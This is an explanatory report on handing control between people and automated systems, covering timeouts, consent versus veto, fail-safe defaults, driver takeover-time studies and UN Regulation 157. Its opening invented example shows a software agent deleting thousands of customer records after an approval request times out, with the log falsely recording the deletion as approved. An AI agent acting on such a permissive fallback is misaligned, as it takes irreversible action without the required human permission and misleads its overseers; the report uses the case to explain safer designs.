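# Handover of control between people and autonomous systems: timeouts, blocked actions and hidden permissive fallbacks

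## What is a handover of control, and what is a hidden permissive fallback?

A handover is the transfer of control, or of a pending decision, between a machine and a person, or between two people operating a machine. Handovers happen in cars, aircraft, ships, trains, industrial plants and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). They are a safety problem because a machine often hands over just when it reaches the limit of what it can do, and the person may respond late, wrongly or not at all.

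In an invented example, a software agent tidies the customer database of a small electricity supplier. On a Friday evening it flags 4,000 accounts as duplicates and prepares to delete them. Company policy requires the duty engineer's permission for any deletion, so the agent sends the engineer a message and starts a ten-minute timer. The engineer is driving home and does not see the message. After ten minutes the approval program returns an empty reply. The next piece of code checks only whether the reply contains a refusal. It finds none, so the deletion runs and is logged as "approved".

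The deletion was a *blocked action*, one that the system may not carry out until a stated condition holds. A *timeout* occurred when the ten minutes passed without a valid answer. A *fallback* is whatever a system does when its normal way of working, or the answer it waits for, is unavailable. This fallback let the deletion go ahead without the required permission, so it was a *permissive fallback*. Nobody responsible for the database knew that the code worked this way, and the log hid it afterwards, so it was a *hidden permissive fallback*.

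The company could have used a *restrictive default*, a rule that withholds the action unless valid permission has arrived. It could have added *escalation*, which follows an unanswered request with a stronger warning, a request to another person or an automatic response, in a fixed order. Above all, it lacked *deterministic behaviour*, which here means exactly one specified response for each state and event, including a timeout. Nobody had specified how the code should respond to an empty reply, and the response it gave was accidental.

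The electricity supplier could have left the duplicates until Monday with almost no harm, so the system was already in a *safe state*, a condition that it can hold with acceptably low risk. A car at motorway speed is not in a safe state. When its automation reaches a limit, it issues a *takeover request*, the signal that a person must take control (UN vehicle rules call this a "transition demand"). The *time budget* is the time between the request and the moment after which nobody can avoid the harm. If no driver responds, the car may attempt a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, an automatic procedure for reaching a safe state, such as standing still off the road.

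### Directions and steps

Control can pass from machine to person, from person to machine, or from one person to another. An ordinary flight includes many such transfers. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes pilots who control both course and altitude during takeoff, hand altitude to the automation during the climb, often hand over both during the cruise, and take one back for the descent. When control passes between pilots, one announces the transfer, the other acknowledges it aloud, and both check that it has happened. A shift change in a control room is also a transfer between people, but it is slower and usually involves more paperwork.

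Inagaki, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, calls this *trading* of control and separates it from *sharing*, in which person and machine work on one function at the same time. A lane-keeping system that adds a little torque while the driver steers is sharing control. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because under sharing each side can be only partly in control. A driver who feels the wheel move may not know how much of the steering would remain if the system stopped working.

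A handover from machine to person has five steps, and a fault at any of them can make the handover fail. The machine detects its limit, it warns the person, the person regains awareness of the situation, the person takes the controls (or answers the pending question), and both sides confirm who has control.

A machine must detect that it has reached a limit before it can hand over control. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build software agents, describes escalation triggers that halt an agent when it meets sensitive data or an irreversible operation, or when its confidence falls below a threshold. The confidence trigger will not halt an agent that is confident but wrong. Engineers call a loss of function or a change of mode a *silent failure* when it triggers no effective warning.

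Designers sometimes delay a warning on purpose. Inagaki gives the example of an engine that catches fire during takeoff. The fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds have passed since it reached takeoff decision speed, presumably because the crew has more urgent things to do.

Drivers usually take longer to regain awareness than to put a hand on the wheel, and a machine can observe their hands much better than their awareness. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle rules for much of the world, requires driver-assistance systems to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, the eyes on the road, or both. UNECE concedes that this monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the task.

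### Supervising, being on call, and having no part in the fallback

How much a person must do in a handover depends on what they were supposed to be doing beforehand. The standards body SAE International sorts car automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the important boundaries for handovers are those between Levels 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises it constantly. Under UNECE's regulation for these systems, no responsibility passes from the driver to the car, so legally there is nothing to hand back. In practice the driver has stopped steering and must start again, often without any request from the car, because noticing the problem is the driver's job. UNECE also expects that drivers will supervise less as the system improves. If a driver ignores the warnings and takes no control action, the regulation requires the car to stop completely.

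At Level 3, the car does all of the driving within the conditions it is designed for. The driver may attend to something else but must respond to a takeover request. This level depends most heavily on the handover because the system relies on a driver who is allowed not to be watching.

A Level 4 car operating within its design conditions needs no person as its fallback and must reach a safe state by itself. People may still be involved through *remote assistance*, in which someone at a distance gives the car advice or decisions without steering it directly. A car that waits for this advice is waiting for a person to decide, so even without a driver, there is still the question of what it does when no answer comes.

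### Consent and veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers might divide the control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It introduced a ten-step scale of automation, unrelated to SAE's levels. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. Silence from the human has a different effect at levels 5 and 6. In the shortened version that Inagaki reproduces, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it carries out the action unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

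| What the person does | Level 5: action by consent | Level 6: action unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes | The computer acts | The computer acts |
| Says no | The computer does not act | The computer does not act |
| Says nothing | The computer does not act | The computer acts |

The two arrangements differ only in the bottom row, where silence means "no" at level 5 and "yes" at level 6. Demonstrations in which somebody always answers therefore can't reveal the difference. A person may be silent because they read the message and agreed with it, because they are asleep, or because the message went to a spam folder. If their pager is broken, the work stops under consent but goes ahead under veto.

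According to Inagaki, the human remains the final authority up to level 5, but may no longer be from level 6. There are still good reasons to use level 6 or higher. His example is a system that prevents combat aircraft from colliding with the ground. It gives a "pull-up" warning and does nothing more if the pilot reacts strongly enough. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre. An unconscious pilot cannot consent, so if the system required consent, the aircraft would hit the ground.

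Speed is another reason. Inagaki also reports a computer simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. It compared levels 5, 6 and 7 (at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the human). Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, and level 7 was best for the operators' mental workload. The simulation covered only one procedure, but its results make it hard to argue that requiring consent is always safer.

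*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, similarly supports acting without approval where the action is reversible or there is too little time for a competent review. It also warns that people who must approve a large volume of actions one by one become complacent, and that such approval catches fewer errors than checking a sample of actions by an agent with well-set bounds. Consent is also worth little unless it is informed. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios to study how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affect people's ability to judge what a machine proposes.

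A veto is useful only if the person has a chance to use it. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) note that in the original table, the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The shortened list says "a restricted time to veto", which is a much weaker guarantee. A two-second window would satisfy the shortened wording, but for most decisions it would not be "plenty of time". Johnson and colleagues also note that the functions listed for this level include no stop command, although a veto needs one.

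A person with a stop command and enough time to use it still has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposal to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths while air traffic controllers handled only the exceptions. Early intervention is hard to justify because it reduces airspace capacity, and the controllers' workload makes it hard to carry out. If they wait, they take over a situation that is already getting worse.

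A workshop report by the US National Research Council uses lift doors as a very simple example of a human overriding automation. The doors close by themselves unless someone presses the "door open" button. This veto works better than most vetoes over software agents because the person can see the doors moving and has the button within reach.

Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank's table dealt with "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched the scale to cover whole systems. The same agent can need consent to delete a file but send a reminder unless someone vetoes it, so calling it "a level 5 system" doesn't help much in predicting what it will do when a particular request goes unanswered.

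### Fail-safe defaults, and failing closed, open or operational

Computer security has a rule for the bottom row of that table, called *fail-safe defaults*. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. The rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A system that follows it denies access by default and grants it only under identified conditions.

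Their main argument is about what happens when the designer makes a mistake. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain until someone repairs it. A faulty mechanism that lists exclusions tends to admit people who should stay out, and in normal use nobody may notice. This explains much of why permissive fallbacks stay hidden, since an unwanted approval looks like normal operation.

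The principle comes from the protection of stored information, where refusing access for an hour is often tolerable. It does not carry over whole to machines that move. Engineers distinguish three ways of behaving after a fault. A system that *fails closed* withholds the action or passage it controls, as a firewall does when it blocks all traffic after a crash. A system that *fails open* allows it, as an electric door lock does when it releases in a power cut. A system that *fails operational* keeps its function going, usually on duplicate equipment, as an airliner's flight controls must. (The words mislead in electrical work, where a closed switch is the one that lets current through.)

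None of the three is safe everywhere. A fuel valve on a burner should fail closed, but a cooling-water valve on a reactor that can overheat should usually fail open. A firewall that fails closed protects a company's data but may cut a hospital ward off from its patient records. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves count denying use to authorised people as a security violation, so an attacker may want the shutdown that a fail-closed design provides. Failing operational costs more, and it keeps a system running even when stopping might have been safer, for example when both computers hold the same wrong data. A single door can also need different rules for each direction. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

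### Open and hidden permissive fallbacks

In this report, "permissive" always describes a fallback that lets the action or operation continue. In industrial control, a *permissive* is a condition that must hold before equipment may start, such as sufficient oil pressure before a compressor runs. Because the machine stays off if the condition is missing, this is close to a restrictive default and nearly the opposite of a permissive fallback. A chemical plant engineer and a software developer can therefore use the same word to mean contrary things.

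A permissive fallback may be reasonable. Suppose an office door normally requires a badge, but its lock releases when the power fails. The fallback is permissive because people can then pass without the required check. But somebody chose it after weighing the risk of burglary against the risk of fire, the building's staff know about it, and an alarm sounds when the lock releases. Now suppose the same lock also releases for a minute whenever its controller restarts after a software update, with no alarm. The mechanism is the same, and the risk may even be smaller because the door is unlocked so briefly, but nobody has weighed that risk and nobody will be guarding the door.

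A fallback is hidden if the people responsible don't know that it exists, or if they know about it from a manual but can't see when it takes effect. Documenting the rule therefore solves only half of the problem. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing companies' software agents, specifies that an approved request continues, a rejected one terminates, and one that times out either terminates or goes on hold. Both timeout responses are restrictive, but the exact behaviour depends on how each organisation configures the system. A manager who wants to know what will happen when nobody answers a request has to check the running configuration, and preferably test it by letting a request time out.

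## How long does a person need to take over safely?

In experiments, drivers usually brake or steer two to six seconds after a takeover request, but the slowest need more than 20 seconds. Ship captains estimate that they need about three minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. Industrial plant operators may arrive up to half an hour before they take over, to get a sense of what the process is doing. These figures measure different things, and none of them is a safe time limit by itself. The time a person needs depends on what they were doing before, how much they must understand before they act, and whether they received a warning.

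### Why monitoring makes people slow to take over

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants and gives some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that watching the machine makes people worse at taking over.

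One reason is that people lose vigilance. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms can reduce the need to watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down readings at intervals does not solve the problem either, because people can copy a number without noticing what it is.

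A person who is only watching also loses situation awareness, the understanding of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. According to Bainbridge, an operator who runs a plant by hand keeps predictions, half-made decisions and an idea of their next actions in their head. This mental picture takes time to build, which is why manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early. Someone who has to act at once has only minimal information to act on.

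Operators also lose skill when they don't practise. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again, and will be taking over just when the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have learned to do so. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

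Later researchers added surprise to this list, and driving experiments give some idea of how much it slows people down. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers responded about one second faster the second time they had to take over than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In most of the studies the same people went through several conditions, so the published averages include practised responses. An owner who has had no take-over request in three months is like a first-time participant, and will probably be slower than those averages suggest.

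Training can help people take over safely, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, points out that airline pilots practise rare failures in simulators and still sometimes fail to recover the aircraft, while drivers can buy comparable automation without any extra training.

### The driving experiments of 2013 to 2019

*"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an early and much-copied experiment. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. The participants worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove at 120 km/h. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed an accident in their lane, just as a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half of the participants were then five seconds from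 a collision, and the other half were seven seconds away. A separate group of 17 people drove the same route manually and received no warning. After exclusions, the analysis covered 28 participants from the automated group and 13 from the manual group.

The drivers given five seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. Those given seven seconds first braked after 3.10 seconds and first steered after 3.65 seconds. They used the extra time partly to decide and partly to carry out the manoeuvre. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) points out that seven seconds became a common setting in later experiments even though drivers in the original experiment had poor situation awareness with that much time.

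Most handovers will probably be for routine reasons, such as approaching a motorway exit, rather than an accident just ahead. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, therefore measured how long people take to resume control when there is no urgency. Their 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph in a stationary simulator while either monitoring the system or reading. The car occasionally prompted them to resume control, which they had been told to do only when they felt safe.

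Drivers who were only monitoring took a median of 4.6 seconds to take back control, and those who were reading took 6.1 seconds. In the earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, the median was 2.5 seconds. Times varied widely, from 2.0 to 25.8 seconds for monitoring drivers and from 3.2 to 21.0 seconds for readers, so the slowest response came from a driver who was only monitoring. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the press release on the study, advised designers to look at the range of times and not just the average.

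The slowest drivers may have been able to react faster, since nobody had asked them to hurry. But each person took over about a dozen times per drive, so the requests can hardly have surprised them, and this probably made them quicker than they would be on an ordinary journey.

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Comparisons within studies, where the experimenters changed one condition and kept the others the same, are more useful than this overall mean.

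| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower | Six or more studies |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s slower | Six or more studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and idle | 1.19 s slower | Four or five studies |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | Six or more studies |
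| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | Six or more studies |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | Four or five studies |

The first row shows that giving people more time made them slower to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the difference between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel, which is desirable. A short takeover time is therefore a poor design target, and a low average doesn't show that a car maker's system is safe.

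The meta-analysis also cannot supply a safe time limit, as the paper acknowledges. Its data are averages, but collisions depend on the slowest responses. Some participants in the underlying experiments never responded, and the published averages leave them out even though they matter most for safety.

### Holding the wheel and being in control

Researchers often measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which many define as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Others stop measuring earlier. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), a simulator study of how attention affects takeovers, drivers had eight seconds to take back control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button, and a person can push a button without having looked at the road.

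According to Liang and colleagues, the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready varies little across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer, and the time varies more. In its rules on driver monitoring, UNECE also acknowledges this difference between physical readiness and understanding.

In the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers taking over from automation with five seconds' warning produced mean accelerations of 6.8 metres per second squared, against 2.9 for manual drivers. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. The automated drivers with seven seconds still swerved or braked harder than the manual drivers with five, so two extra seconds did not make up for having been out of touch with the traffic. The manual groups were very small, with eight and five drivers, but the differences were large.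 Only a minority of the automated drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused a crash.

A faster takeover can be less safe. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers who had little time reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. A comparison of takeover times alone would rank these drivers as the best performers.

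In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues separately predict whether the driver will respond, how soon, and how well. In their simulator, the driver had to steer around an obstacle. Moving less than 3.5 metres sideways meant staying in the blocked lane, and moving more than seven metres meant swerving too far. They measured takeover time as the time until the driver pressed two buttons on the steering wheel, so a driver could record a short takeover time and still hit the obstacle.

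The time drivers need to recover fully is much less certain than the time they need to reach the wheel. Eriksson's thesis describes an experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) in which the automation switched itself off without a prior takeover request. Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. That is several times the usual average, and drivers may have spent part of that time working out why the car had stopped driving itself.

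### What the newer studies change

The 2025 review by Liang and colleagues, which covers 100 articles, suggests that researchers are unlikely to find the single correct number of seconds that studies in the 2010s encouraged them to look for. Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds in the review's main comparison, and one study found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The recommendations differ partly because traffic and speed vary, and partly because researchers have different goals, such as avoiding crashes, keeping drivers comfortable or not holding up traffic.

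One experiment in the review gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over. Mean takeover times were 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds, respectively, so drivers acted about as soon with 15 seconds as with 7. The researchers still recommended 15 seconds, though they could have concluded that 4 was plenty if they had looked only at when drivers first acted.

Liang and colleagues propose looking instead at the *takeover buffer*, the part of the time budget left after the driver has taken over. A negative buffer means that the driver needed more time than the budget allowed. They expect the best buffer to be positive but small, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. This is still a hypothesis, and nobody has worked out how large the buffer should be.

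They also argue that the car should adapt the time budget to the driver and the situation. In one study, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. It is difficult to predict how much time a particular driver will need. Pakdamanian and colleagues report that earlier prediction models were only 61 to 79 percent accurate, which they consider too low for practical use. A car that wrongly predicts a fast response will warn too late, so an adaptive budget would still need a generous minimum.

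Researchers have also begun to test drivers who have been asleep, not just distracted. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), the simulator seat reclined to 45 degrees and a voice told participants whether they were allowed to sleep. When they had to take over, the car raised the seat and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and then continuously for the last five. If the 30 seconds ran out, the car came to a standstill, so the design no longer assumed that the driver would respond. The time allowed was more than four times the seven seconds of 2013.

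Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. The overall mean was 1.14 seconds, less than half the mean in the meta-analysis. But the drivers were probably employees testing prototypes, whose job was to watch for trouble. The figures are therefore better evidence about attentive professionals than about future customers of a Level 3 car, who may be reading a magazine when they need to take over.

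### When no request comes

When an automated vehicle fails without alerting the driver, the driver must detect the failure as well as respond to it. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) lists several ways this can happen. The system may malfunction, reach a limit it cannot detect, or misclassify an object on the road.

Experimental evidence on takeovers without a request is limited. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, only 34 of the 520 average takeover times came from such conditions. In direct comparisons, the mean was 0.58 seconds longer without a request. That difference is surprisingly small, and almost certainly too low for real silent failures. The studies had to start timing at a visible event, such as a car braking, but many silent failures begin with nothing so obvious. The averages also excluded participants who never noticed the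 event.

The manual drivers in the 2013 experiment had no warning, but they were already watching the road. In the five-second condition they acted 1.23 seconds after the accident came into view, well before the drivers using automation who had heard an alarm. The figure comes from only four people, because Gold and colleagues excluded a fifth who changed lane too early, but it suggests that a warning is a poor substitute for already watching the road.

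Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. Suppose a pipe in a heating system is slowly clogging. The controller opens a valve a little further every hour to compensate, so the operator sees a steady temperature. When the valve is fully open the temperature starts to fall, and by then the operator has lost several hours in which to clean the pipe. Bainbridge called this camouflage. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and should monitor unusual control movements as well as unusual results.

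### The time-budget condition

A handover can succeed only if everything that must happen fits into the time available:

**detection + warning + human response + manoeuvre ≤ time to harm**

The four steps on the left happen in sequence. Their total and the time to harm are both measured from the same event, such as an obstacle coming within range of the sensors. *Detection* is the time the machine takes to establish that it can't cope, and *warning* is the time it takes to get a noticeable signal to the person. *Human response* runs from that signal to the person's first deliberate action. The *manoeuvre* is whatever the person must then do to avoid the harm. In a silent failure, the machine neither detects the problem nor warns the person, so the time the person takes to notice the problem replaces the first two steps.

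Many driving studies measure the time budget up to the collision, so the seven seconds in the 2013 experiment had to cover the swerve as well as the decision. For this purpose, the time budget should end when harm becomes unavoidable, and by that measure those drivers had less than seven seconds.

A Level 3 car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres per second. If its sensors recognise a stationary obstacle 300 metres ahead, the car will reach it in nine seconds. If the computer needs half a second to find that it has no safe plan, the alarm takes another half second, and steering smoothly around the obstacle takes three seconds, the driver has five seconds to respond.

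Whether five seconds is enough depends on the whole distribution of response times. Suppose they follow a log-normal distribution, which resembles a bell curve with its slow side stretched out, with a median of 6 seconds and a mean of 6.5 seconds (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is then 0.4). The median is close to that of the readers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. About one response in a thousand takes longer than 20.7 seconds, which is close to the slowest reader's time. The middle of the distribution is somewhat wider than in the experiment's data.

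| Deadline for the driver's response | Share who respond too late | Late responses per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 68% | 68,000 |
| 6.5 s (the mean) | 42% | 42,000 |
| 10 s | 10% | 10,000 |
| 15 s | 1.1% | 1,100 |
| 20 s | 0.13% | 130 |
| 30 s | 0.003% | 3 |

A deadline at the mean fails 42 percent of these drivers. Human-factors designers have often aimed to accommodate 90 percent of the population, which is reasonable for the height of a seat. Here it would mean a deadline of ten seconds and 10,000 late responses in every 100,000 requests. (Ten seconds is also how long UN rules normally make a Level 3 car wait for the driver before it may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre.)

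The estimates in the table's upper rows are too pessimistic because the distribution describes people who were in no hurry. Many of them would respond sooner to an urgent alarm, though they would probably steer worse. The bottom row is too optimistic because a log-normal curve assumes that everybody eventually responds, but a driver who has fainted won't respond by any deadline. A longer deadline reduces only the number of late responses, so the car needs a fallback however long the deadline is.

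Engineers can change the other terms more easily than the driver's response time. At 80 km/h the same obstacle is 13.5 seconds away. If the machine's delays and the manoeuvre take as long as before, the driver has 9.5 seconds, and the share of late responses drops from 68 to 13 percent. Sensors with a longer range have a similar effect, as does a car that begins to brake while it waits for the driver to respond.

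Planned handovers seldom need to be rushed. Eriksson's thesis criticises experiments that gave drivers 0 to 12 seconds to take over before roadworks, merging lanes or missing lane markings, because satellite positioning and online maps can often show such places well in advance.

### What simulators cannot show

Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, five used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat the same emergency exactly without hurting anyone, and Zhang and colleagues think they probably show the direction of an effect correctly. If using a handheld phone slows people's responses in a simulator, it most likely does so on the road. The measured response times are less reliable. Participants know they cannot be injured, which may make them slower than they would be in real danger, but they also know they are in an experiment where something is likely to happen, which may make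 them faster. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The lack of evidence on long exposure is a more serious gap. The drivers in the 2013 experiment had been in automated mode for about 14 minutes when the alarm sounded, roughly half the time Bainbridge says it takes for vigilance to fail. An owner may use the system for an hour every working day and go months without an emergency. Over that time trust grows and driving skill may fade, and a single laboratory session can't reproduce either effect.

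Researchers can let people doze in a simulator and wake them, as the 2025 study did, but it is much harder to reproduce a driver who has fallen asleep against the rules after a night shift, or who has been drinking. The published studies seldom recorded how drowsy their participants were, so the meta-analysis could not include drowsiness. It also notes that accidents may come from responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, which are fewer than one in 100,000. An experiment with 30 participants has almost no chance of recording one.

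### Minutes on ships, and longer in plants

On a ship, the person who must take over may not be on the bridge. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) sought evidence on future automated ships by asking 47 qualified captains about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. These calls resemble a handover from automation because the captain takes over a ship that he or she has not been controlling.

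The captains estimated that getting to the bridge and understanding the situation well enough to decide takes them an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. The highest estimates were 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 minutes for routine cases. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

For the most stressful call of their careers, the captains remembered needing an average of 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 available, which leaves a buffer of five minutes. But averages are as misleading here as they are in cars. Nine of the 47 gave five minutes as their emergency time, during which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. A captain who needed the full ten minutes would have arrived after the average 8.1 minutes had run out.

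The survey relies on memory and a small, self-selected sample, so it gives only a rough order of magnitude. Part of the delay is also walking time. An operator already sitting at a remote-control desk would be faster, and Wróbel and colleagues mention other studies that suggest about 20 seconds or more for people already in the control room.

The results on warnings may matter more for automated ships than the times do. In the 37 most stressful cases, the captains rated the junior officer's handover as ineffective once, and the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment as ineffective 11 times. On a ship without an officer on watch, the person taking over would have only the alarms and displays to rely on.

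Handover takes even longer in process plants. The 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge mentions are for a handover between people when the plant is running normally and the previous operator is still there. In an abnormal situation, the operator has less time and a harder problem. People in plants and on ships need longer than drivers because they have more to find out, not because they are slower. A large vessel or a chemical process usually changes slowly enough to give them that time.

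Bainbridge set limits on what a designer may expect of the operator, depending on how fast a failure develops. Manual shutdown is acceptable if the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses that they have practised on a realistic simulator until they are automatic. If a failure develops within a few seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they can't build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

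## What do existing rules require when nobody answers in time?

When nobody answers in time, a Level 3 car must stop, a train must brake, and a ship's alarm must alert more of the crew while the ship keeps moving. US Defense Department policy requires a weapon to break off its attack or obtain new instructions. Most of these rules specify the order of events quite precisely but are less consistent about when the waiting must end.

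### Regulation 157: at least ten seconds, then a stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets out the most detailed sequence. These systems drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves during a minimum risk manoeuvre. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm briefing, wrongly lists Regulation 157 under driver assistance. The system, when active, has primary control of the car instead of the driver.

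The sequence begins with a takeover request. If a limit is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. If the limit is unexpected, such as missing lane markings or a load that has fallen from a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The same applies to a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

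The car keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the traffic requires it. It shows a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and it shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens (it can't shut off a driver's own phone). It must also control the wipers, demister and lights as needed for the driver to see the road. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration, and it must stay at that strength until the request ends.

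If the driver has still not taken over, the car must start a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. That is firm braking, though only braking above 5 counts as an emergency manoeuvre under the regulation. The car may brake harder for a very short time to rouse the driver.

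The 4 m/s² deceleration limit in Regulation 157 may be a design target that a car can exceed for good reason. In its regulation on driver assistance, UNECE explains that "shall aim to" marks requirements that a system should generally meet but sometimes cannot, depending on the circumstances. Regulation 157 uses similar wording for the limit, though it may not have the same meaning there.

The car must stop where doing so reduces the risk most under the circumstances. This may be the hard shoulder or, if the car cannot reach it safely, its own lane, though stopping there is also dangerous. The car normally waits at least three seconds after starting the stopping manoeuvre before changing lanes, unless the shoulder is about to end or the lane change would be no more critical than an ordinary one.

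The manoeuvre may begin without the ten-second wait after a severe failure, such as a loss of power supply, brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures allow this. After such a failure, the system may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, and it is required only to aim to make a safe handover possible.

Once the car has stopped, the system must switch off. The hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off, and the car may not move away without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the automation until the next "engine start/run cycle", which in practice means switching the car off and on again. If the car makes an emergency stop for an obstacle, however, the system keeps operating and may drive off again by itself. The stricter restart rule therefore applies only when a person failed to respond or the system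 failed.

### What counts as an answer

A rule on unanswered requests must also define what counts as an answer. Under Regulation 157, the driver answers a takeover request by switching the system off, and the regulation restricts how the driver can do this.

A driver who is holding the wheel can answer by steering firmly enough to override the system, or by braking or accelerating. Taking hold of the wheel also counts, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive. It needs evidence that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. If the driver grabs the wheel while staring at a phone, that does not count as an answer and the countdown continues.

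The off switch must also resist accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system is switched off. Pressing the brake while nobody is holding the wheel slows the car but doesn't switch the system off. If the brake input exceeds a set threshold, it triggers a takeover request. These conditions are stricter than those in many of the driving experiments, in which pressing a button was enough to end the measured takeover time, but they still can't establish that the driver understands the traffic.

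When the driver switches the system off, the regulation also forbids the car from dropping automatically into a lesser function that continues to steer or control the speed. Such a permissive fallback would make the handover smoother, but the driver could easily fail to notice it and believe that the car was still driving itself. The only exceptions are corrective steering that fades out as the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency systems such as automatic braking.

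### The driver counts as absent until two signs show otherwise

A takeover request is of little use if the driver is unconscious, so the car must check beforehand that the driver is available. Regulation 157 sets a restrictive default. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Examples include an input to a control that only the driver uses, blinking, eye closure, and deliberate movement of the head or body.

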